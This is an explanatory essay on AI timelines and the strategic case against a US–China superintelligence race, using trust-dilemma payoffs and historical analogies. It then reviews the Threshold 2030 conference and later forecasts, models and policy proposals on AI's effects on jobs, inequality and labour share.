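Qureshi thought that the number of plausible routes should increase confidence in short timelines. A reader asked whether seven plausible routes together made short timelines likely. Qureshi agreed that numbers would help, but had tried to build a model and dropped it because small changes in its inputs produced wildly different results. Counting routes can also mislead when the routes share assumptions. New Spark, New Engine and Dual Engine all need automated research, so an obstacle to automating research would block all three.

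Evidence from 2026 makes that obstacle look less likely. In "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models. These agents cannot yet replace a researcher, but the Straight Path scenario, in which AI never speeds up its own development, has become hard to believe.

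In "Q3.5 Timelines Update", the AI Futures Project (November 2026) expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecast depends heavily on its main evidence, an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. If the forecast is even roughly right, 2035 was a cautious horizon, and governments face the situation in the first column of the strategy comparison. In that column, Cooperative Development, the strategy closest to current Western policy, is no longer the preferred choice, which leaves racing or a moratorium.

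### The case against racing

The argument for a race is that the US must build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything) before China does, because it would give China a decisive strategic advantage. "Decisive strategic advantage" is philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let one actor achieve complete world domination. In November 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

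In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) used two of this argument's own assumptions against it. They supposed that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. They argued that three dangers follow from these assumptions.

The first is war. If American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have good reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike. China might not attack if it did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The US could try to keep the project secret, but that is unlikely to work at that scale. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for the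 US to use any of its lead to work on safety.

The second danger is loss of control. A military lead is decisive only if AI improves too quickly for rivals to catch up or intervene. Progress that fast also leaves safety researchers the least time to adapt their methods, and losing control of a system that can defeat armies would be especially dangerous.

Even a controlled superintelligence could destroy liberal democracy, because the few people in charge of it would have an overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens. A race makes this worse by requiring speed and secrecy, which leave little room for public oversight.

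Katzke and Futerman concluded that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so even imperfect inspections could sustain an agreement.

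This result depends on a lone racer gaining little. If winning alone were worth 9, a government would have to be more than 50% confident that its rival wouldn't race before it chose not to race itself. If winning alone were worth more than 10, the government would race whatever its rival did, which is the prisoner's dilemma. The three dangers are a good reason to set the value low, but a government that is confident it can control superintelligence will set it higher.

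Inspection may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman hoped. They expected a superintelligence project to need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and to be distinguishable from most civilian AI. They acknowledged that training spread over many sites, or much more efficient algorithms, could change this. But the leading developers are companies, and OpenAI said in "Research acceleration" (September 2026) that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Inspectors would have to distinguish commercial AI from a superintelligence project even though the same project might be both.

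### Is a decisive advantage attainable?

Convergence's second paper on racing questions the assumption that the first accepts. Bagiński (2025), in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, developed many details of the argument in conversations with Shovelain, who is otherwise mostly absent from this strand of work. It separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to run together:

1. AI could, in principle, give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
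2. It would be good for the US to get that advantage first.
3. The US can get it in present circumstances, soon enough to justify the investment.
4. Racing is the best way for the US to make its values prevail, even after rivals react.

Bagiński mainly doubts the third claim. The US was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to impose the governments it wanted. China is much stronger than any of those opponents were. It is also uncertain whether recursive improvement can produce a large enough lead in time.

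If the third claim is false, a race could end in a stalemate like the Cold War, with more destructive weapons on both sides. Or the US could gain a limited lead and not know how to use it, as in the 1950s, when it did not attack Moscow to stop the Soviet Union catching up. Sabotage would also be difficult. Stuxnet, the computer attack on Iran's nuclear programme, took years to prepare, and China has far more technical staff than Iran.

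These examples concern whether the US could impose its values at an acceptable moral cost, but an advocate of racing might only want to stop China from building superintelligence. Destroying or disabling data centres is a smaller task than governing a hostile country, but it could still start a war, so the first danger in *The Manhattan Trap* still applies.

Advocates also answer that China will race whatever the US does, so restraint would only give up the lead. In early 2025, Bagiński found no clear evidence that China was seeking world domination through AI, and warned that an American project might create the rival its advocates feared. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a less purely military plan. A coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente", would restrict its adversaries' access to chips and use AI to gain "robust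 military superiority". It would also offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in exchange for their support, until even its worst adversaries were better off accepting.

Amodei thought even a temporary lead might be enough for the plan to work. Bagiński replied that the lead would probably be short, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had almost matched OpenAI's o1 model and China could eventually make its own chips. But automated research could make a short lead matter more. If AI made research five times faster, six months would bring two and a half years of progress at the old pace. This strengthens both the case for the entente and the worry about losing control.

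Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. That same weekend, OpenAI described how it was using AI to speed up its own research. A participant in a trust dilemma might behave this way if it wanted everyone to slow down but had no assurance that its rivals would, though one scientist's view is weak evidence about what governments want.

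## What did Threshold 2030 conclude about AI and the economy?

The Threshold 2030 conference examined what AI would do to jobs, wages and inequality by the end of the decade, whereas Convergence's strategy work was mostly about whether humanity would survive the arrival of advanced AI. Convergence and Metaculus hosted the conference in Boston on 30 and 31 October 2024, with funding from FLI. The thirty participants were economists, AI policy experts and professional forecasters from organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the OECD, the UN and MIT. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2025) summarised the results in *Conference Report* the following February.

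### Three scenarios and five models

The organisers gave participants three descriptions of AI in 2030 and asked them to set aside their own views about which was likely. In the first, AI systems are better versions of the language models of 2024 and still act mainly when people direct them. In the second, they beat people at 95% of well-defined tasks but still need supervision, because they are worse at combining tasks and communicating with people. In the third, they match or surpass people at all cognitive work and can step into nearly any job. The descriptions cover what AI can do but not how widely companies use it.

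On the first day, in an exercise called worldbuilding, participants wrote more than 100 pages about life in these scenarios. In the mildest scenario, they described modest unemployment and lower wages in creative industries. In the strongest, unemployment reached 40% and governments introduced a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Participants generally expected wealth to go to technology companies and other owners of capital, and digital services to become cheaper sooner than physical goods. Some imagined AI systems writing most of the political agenda, or having a limited legal personality like a company's.

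On the second day, five groups drew causal diagrams that connected measurable facts to an economic outcome. One group used the median length of a clinical trial as a sign of how governments regulate AI in drug testing, which affects total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The other groups modelled the spread of AI, income inequality, the GDP of developing countries and quality of life. The group on developing countries expected them to lose some outsourced work but also to supply energy and raw materials to the AI industry. It used India as a test case and thought that a large pool of technical talent could offset some of the disruption to outsourcing.

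### From driverless taxis to the Palma ratio

The inequality group used the Palma ratio, which is the income share of the richest 10% divided by that of the poorest 40%. If the richest 10% receive 30% of all income and the poorest 40% receive 20%, the ratio is 1.5.

The group sorted the causes of change into three kinds. Labour factors include access to AI and how easily workers can change jobs. Capital factors include the cost of deploying AI and stock market movements. The third kind is substitutability, or how readily AI can replace workers rather than make them more productive.

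The group applied its model to transport, where it considered self-driving cars, robot maintenance and the concentration of ride-hailing fleets among fewer owners. In a simplified version of the chain, fleet owners replace their drivers once running a driverless car costs less than paying a driver. Fares that used to pay wages then go to the owners of the cars and software. Some drivers may find work maintaining the vehicles. Others compete for low-paid jobs elsewhere, which holds down wages in those jobs too. If changes like this moved 3% of national income from the poorest 40% to the richest 10%, the ratio in the example would rise from 1.5 to about 1.9.

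But AI may affect office workers more than drivers, and many office workers are in the middle half of the population by income, which the ratio leaves out. If the same 3% of income came from this group, the ratio would rise only to 1.65. Cheaper taxi rides would not change the ratio, because it compares incomes and not what people can buy with them. These gaps support Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that economists need new ways to measure AI's effects.

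### Why the essays and forecasts disagreed

Metaculus also asked participants for numerical forecasts. For 2030, they predicted 9% fewer programmers than in 2024, 6% more physicians and a 2% increase in global unemployment. They expected the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers rather than owners of capital, to stay about the same. They expected global median income to rise by $2.56, apparently per day, roughly in line with existing trends.

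These forecasts describe a very different economy from one with 40% unemployment, but the forecasters used their own beliefs about how AI would develop, while the essay writers had to assume a scenario. So someone could expect mass unemployment in the third scenario and still think that scenario unlikely by 2030.

A rough calculation gives the third scenario a probability of about 6%. World unemployment was about 5% in 2024, so a rate of 40% would be 35 percentage points higher. If the third scenario would add 35 points and the others would add none, an expected rise of 2 points implies that the third scenario has a probability of 2/35.

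The calculation assumes that the most extreme figure in the essays is typical of the third scenario. It also assumes that the 2% forecast is an average and means percentage points. It probably does mean percentage points, because 24 forecasters on the open version of the question, Metaculus' *What will the total world unemployment rate be in 2030?* (2024), put the rate at 6.44%, about a point and a half above the 2024 level. A relative increase of 2% would raise unemployment only from 5% to 5.1%.

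The assumption that the unemployment figure is an average is less safe. The forecast for programmers appears to be a median, since Metaculus' *What will be the global number of full time programmers working* (2024) shows a median of 91% of the 2024 number. A median may not reflect a large chance of disaster. If a forecaster gives the third scenario a 30% chance and otherwise expects no change, the median forecast is no change, but the average is a rise of 10.5 points. If the unemployment figure is also a median, participants may have thought the third scenario much more likely than 6%.

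The spread of the forecasts also suggests that they were less conventional than they look. The middle forecast was a 9% fall in the number of programmers, but the range was very wide. In a version of the question with 16 forecasters, Metaculus shows a 25% chance of a fall of more than 43% and a 10% chance of growth of more than 50%.

Even the central forecasts allowed for a lot of disruption. In Metaculus' *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems*, the median forecast from 15 people was that AI would be doing the jobs of 9.75% of workers from end to end in 2030. If unemployment rose by only 2 percentage points, about four in five of those workers would have to find other jobs or stop looking for work.

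Cheng and colleagues thought the modest forecasts showed that participants expected companies to adopt AI slowly. The forecasts alone cannot establish this, because someone who expected weak AI would also have predicted little change. The organisers could have separated the two explanations by asking participants to forecast unemployment in 2030, assuming the third scenario's AI already existed. They did ask for predictions under that scenario in the causal modelling exercise, but only about the measurable facts in each group's diagram.

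Later surveys support the slow-adoption explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists, AI experts and forecasters all expected AI to be significantly more capable by 2030. Yet the economists did not expect major departures from economic trends, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). His two reasons are that general-purpose technologies like electricity took a long time to change the economy, and that productivity will grow unevenly where human labour remains a bottleneck. Cunningham (2025) found that Metaculus forecasts also combined fast AI progress with flat economic variables.

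People can expect much better AI and still predict a fairly normal economy. But these surveys do not show what economists would predict for the third scenario, because "significantly more capable" AI is a much weaker assumption than AI that can do all cognitive work.

### The dispute over labour share

The conference ended with a debate on whether labour share would rise or fall by 2030. One side argued that AI would take time to spread and would make workers more productive in the meantime. It also argued that a "true labour share" could rise if goods and services became cheaper, because wages would buy more. The other side argued that AI was changing from a tool that helps workers into a substitute for them, citing call centres, content creation and transport.

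Most participants moved towards predicting little change by 2030. Sceptics of a large effect noted that labour share had stayed flat through earlier technological changes, including the spread of the internet. This is only weak evidence about the third scenario, because people still had to do most of the thinking after the internet spread. If AI can do that too, employers could use it for that work instead of people.

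Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled this effect in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. In their model, AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work, which raises productivity and forces displaced workers to look for jobs in other occupations. Unemployment therefore depends on how quickly AI displaces people compared with how quickly they find new work.

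In the paper's modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual GDP growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In its substantial scenario, GDP is 8% higher by 2030 and cognitive employment is 4% lower. This scenario fits what the median respondent in a survey of American adults expects. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows by 15% a year, labour share falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

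Even the extreme scenario is milder than the bleakest essays from Boston, but the two results are compatible because AI in the Boston scenario could do all cognitive work rather than half. The forecast of a stable labour share is closest to the modest scenario.

A falling labour share does not have to mean lower pay. If the share fell from 60% to 45% while the economy grew by more than a third, workers as a group would earn more, though people who lost their jobs could be much worse off.

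### Employment since the conference

AI had not caused a general collapse in employment by mid-2026, and economists disagreed about how much it had affected jobs. Windfall Trust, Cheng's present employer, described a Wall Street Journal survey in its June 2026 newsletter, *Brief #13*, in which prominent economists split almost evenly on whether AI was already reducing employment. Jason Furman put the overall effect at "small to zero", while David Autor expected effects within five to ten years. Employers attributed about 40% of layoffs in May 2026 to AI, up from 4.5% across 2025, although total payrolls grew that month. Their explanations are not very reliable, since a company may prefer blaming AI to admitting that business is bad. According to Windfall Trust, Ramp and Revelio Labs found that businesses adopting AI increased employment, including of junior staff. Growing businesses may be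 more likely to adopt AI, however, so this does not prove that AI creates jobs.

Forecasters still expect small changes in employment. On 5 December 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* were that US employment would be 0.94% lower in 2030 than in 2025, and that the number of physicians would be 2.1% higher. These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's short timelines for advanced AI, unless companies take years to adopt it or many people keep jobs it could do.

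The lack of good measurements makes the dispute harder to settle. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that more than 200 economists and 16 Nobel laureates called in July 2026 for urgent work to understand AI's economic effects. Britain had already set up an AI Economics Institute, and Windfall Trust says that more than thirty companies have agreed to share workplace data with it. Unlike national employment figures, such data could show whether a company that adopts AI cuts jobs, hires fewer people or changes what its workers do.

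### From forecasts to policies

Cheng and colleagues also concluded that researchers had written a lot about AI's possible economic effects but had proposed few concrete policies to deal with them. *Forging A New AGI Social Contract* (Cheng, April 2025) introduced a series of essays meant to propose such policies. Contributors to the series included the economist Anton Korinek, Metaculus chief executive Deger Turan, and researchers from Google DeepMind. According to his own biography, Cheng also guided thirty fellows who researched economic policy.

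The social contract here is roughly the arrangement in which most people get their income from work and governments tax that income to pay for public services. Societies have renegotiated it before, through labour law, pensions and public health care, but those changes took decades, and the third scenario would have left governments about five years.

Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* argued for a global dividend that would share concentrated AI wealth around the world if AI broke the link between work and income. A purely national basic income would do little for a call-centre worker in the Philippines whose job went to an American company's AI. A global dividend could reach that worker, but the countries where AI companies make their profits would have to agree to give up some of the revenue.

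Other essays in the series were to cover international taxation and economic rights for AI systems. Coordinated taxes would make it harder for AI companies to move their profits to the country that taxes them least. Economic rights would extend the limited legal personality that some participants had imagined in Boston. They would also raise the question of who benefits from an AI system's earnings, an important question if the aim is to support people who have lost their wages.

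The people who had led Convergence's economic work continued it elsewhere. Cheng had left by January 2026, when Future of Life Institute's *How to Rebuild the Social Contract After AGI (with Deric Cheng)* (2026) introduced him as director of research at the Windfall Trust, a non-profit that prepares governments for AI's economic effects. Adrian Brown founded and runs the trust, according to CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*. Cheng still leads the AGI Social Contract. His co-author Bullock had moved by April 2025, when Cheng listed him under a different organisation, ARI.

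There is no public sign that Shovelain took part in this work. His name is not on the conference report or in the list of contributors to the AGI Social Contract.

Others have since worked to address the shortage of policies. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven policies by their effects on welfare and democratic power, their feasibility, and how well they would hold up in different scenarios. Jacobs had contributed to Cheng's series. Jacobs and Imas both work for Google DeepMind, which has a commercial interest in how governments tax and regulate AI. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026), from the think tank RAND, draws recommendations from 26 games in which participants responded to severe economic disruption caused by AI.

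The Windfall Trust ran its own exercise in Washington in mid-2026, with more than 40 experts in economics, technology and policy. In its scenario for 2030, economic growth has nearly doubled, but underemployment has risen from 8% to 14% and has reached workers with degrees. Participants expected more unrest and lower fertility, and thought retraining would not be enough. Unlike the scenarios in Boston, this one specified what had happened to the economy, so participants could discuss responses without first guessing how quickly companies would adopt AI.

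On 29 and 30 July, the trust held a second workshop in Washington with Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, unions and civil society groups. The 46 participants looked for measures that could start in 2026 and would be useful in either of two futures. In the slow one, disruption is gradual and people mostly suffer from unstable earnings or too few hours. In the fast one, jobs disappear before new ones appear.

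According to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*, participants discussing the United States favoured taxes on AI-generated wealth, wider collective bargaining, more generous unemployment insurance, more training, and public services that do not depend on having a job. They could not agree on which tax, and some opposed government ownership of shares in AI companies. Those discussing the rest of the world thought training most useful in the slow future and preferred public investment and social protection in the fast one.

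Many participants worried that these measures would be too small for the fast future. Some suggested triggers that would expand unemployment insurance automatically, but others replied that governments had historically created such policies only after a crisis. AI's effect on jobs is hard to measure, but triggers could respond to a rise in unemployment without anyone having to prove that AI had caused it.
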